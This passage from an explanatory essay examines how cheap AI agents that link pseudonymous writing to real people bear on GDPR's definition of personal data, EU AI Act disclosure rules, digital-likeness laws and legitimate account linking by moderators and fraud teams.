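Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the developer has to scan its customers' conversations. Sealed hardware is meant to prevent such scanning. Meta has designed Private Processing so that the company can't work out how a model inside it has classified a request. The model could still refuse to identify tidewrack, but nobody at Meta would learn that the same person had tried 500 times.

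### When anonymous text is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, which means information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder of the data or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, taking into account cost, time and the available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the EU Court of Justice held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

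The Court returned to the question in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the board hadn't told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

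The Court decided three points that matter for pseudonymous messages. First, an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so a comment about a bank can still be personal data. Second, data with the names replaced by codes may be personal for someone who can reverse the coding, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Third, the board had to judge its duty to inform people by whether it could identify them itself when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could do so later.

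Cheap AI agents could change the answer for recipients. Ten years ago, a company that held tidewrack's posts without her username could have argued that finding her would take an investigator days. An agent can now do it for a few dollars, so it is much harder to call the effort disproportionate, at least when the writer discusses their work and has a public profile.

The argument is less clear for other writers, because agents seemed able to identify only a few percent of the people in Anthropic's interviews. But a company can't easily tell in advance which people these are, so it is safer to treat the whole collection as personal data. The law also covers wrong matches. If a company records that Hanne wrote someone else's insults, it holds inaccurate personal data about her, which she can ask it to correct.

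In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't reasonably identify the person, and it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change.

The EU's data protection authorities opposed it in February 2026, arguing that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would narrow the protection. AI agents strengthen their objection, because a company could decide that it had no means of identifying tidewrack and pass her posts to someone who could use an agent to identify her.

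The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity. A swimmer who investigates tidewrack out of curiosity and tells nobody may be exempt, but an employer who scans the whole group is not. The law therefore protects better against organisations than against the acquaintances Hanne worries about.

### Laws on AI disclosure and digital likeness

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A company offering an agent that chats with Jonas would have to comply. The duty is harder to apply when an assistant drafts a message and Hanne sends it herself, and a scammer who runs a downloaded model will ignore it.

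The Act has a separate rule on deepfakes, but its definition covers only images, audio and video. The rule for AI-generated text applies to text published to inform people about matters of public interest, so neither rule covers a private message in Hanne's style.

Most laws and proposals on digital likeness don't clearly protect a person's way of writing. For example, Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in 2025, covers realistic digital copies of someone's voice or appearance, and a 2025 Danish proposal would give people rights over imitations of their appearance and voice. Lawmakers have good reason to be cautious about protecting writing style, because a broad right over it could outlaw parody and ordinary literary influence.

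Older laws may be more useful against an impostor. A fraud charge over Jonas's money wouldn't depend on whether the message's style was convincing. California also makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online, including in text, without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. These laws focus on deception and harm, so Hanne wouldn't have to prove that she owns a phrase such as "no worries", but she would still have to find out who the impostor was.

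### Legitimate reasons to link accounts

Finding the impostor might require the same techniques that threaten tidewrack. Moderators link accounts to catch people who return under a new name after a ban, fraud teams do it to find networks of scammers, and police do it to trace threats. Someone receiving abuse from five anonymous accounts has good reason to want to know whether one person runs them all.

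Reused encryption keys could help WhatsApp detect fraud, but they could also expose someone hiding from a stalker. Gegenhuber and colleagues found about 2.3 million keys that appeared on more than one device. Some keys recurred across more than 100,000 phone numbers, and many of the repeated keys showed signs of romance scams or cryptocurrency fraud. The researchers argue that WhatsApp should have noticed the reuse.

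Restricting what strangers can see hinders moderators little, because the service has better evidence, such as which accounts share devices or keys. Hiding senders and deleting records quickly hinder them more, because these measures remove that evidence for everyone. A service for whistleblowers may reasonably accept this, while one where strangers sell things to each other may need to keep more records for longer.

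Account linking by a service also needs limits. If a fraud team scans every account and few have a true match, most of the matches it finds may be wrong. The team should have a person check each match before closing an account, and give the user a way to appeal. Police can ask a court for the records of one suspected account, which exposes far fewer people than searching a whole group for someone who writes like the suspect.
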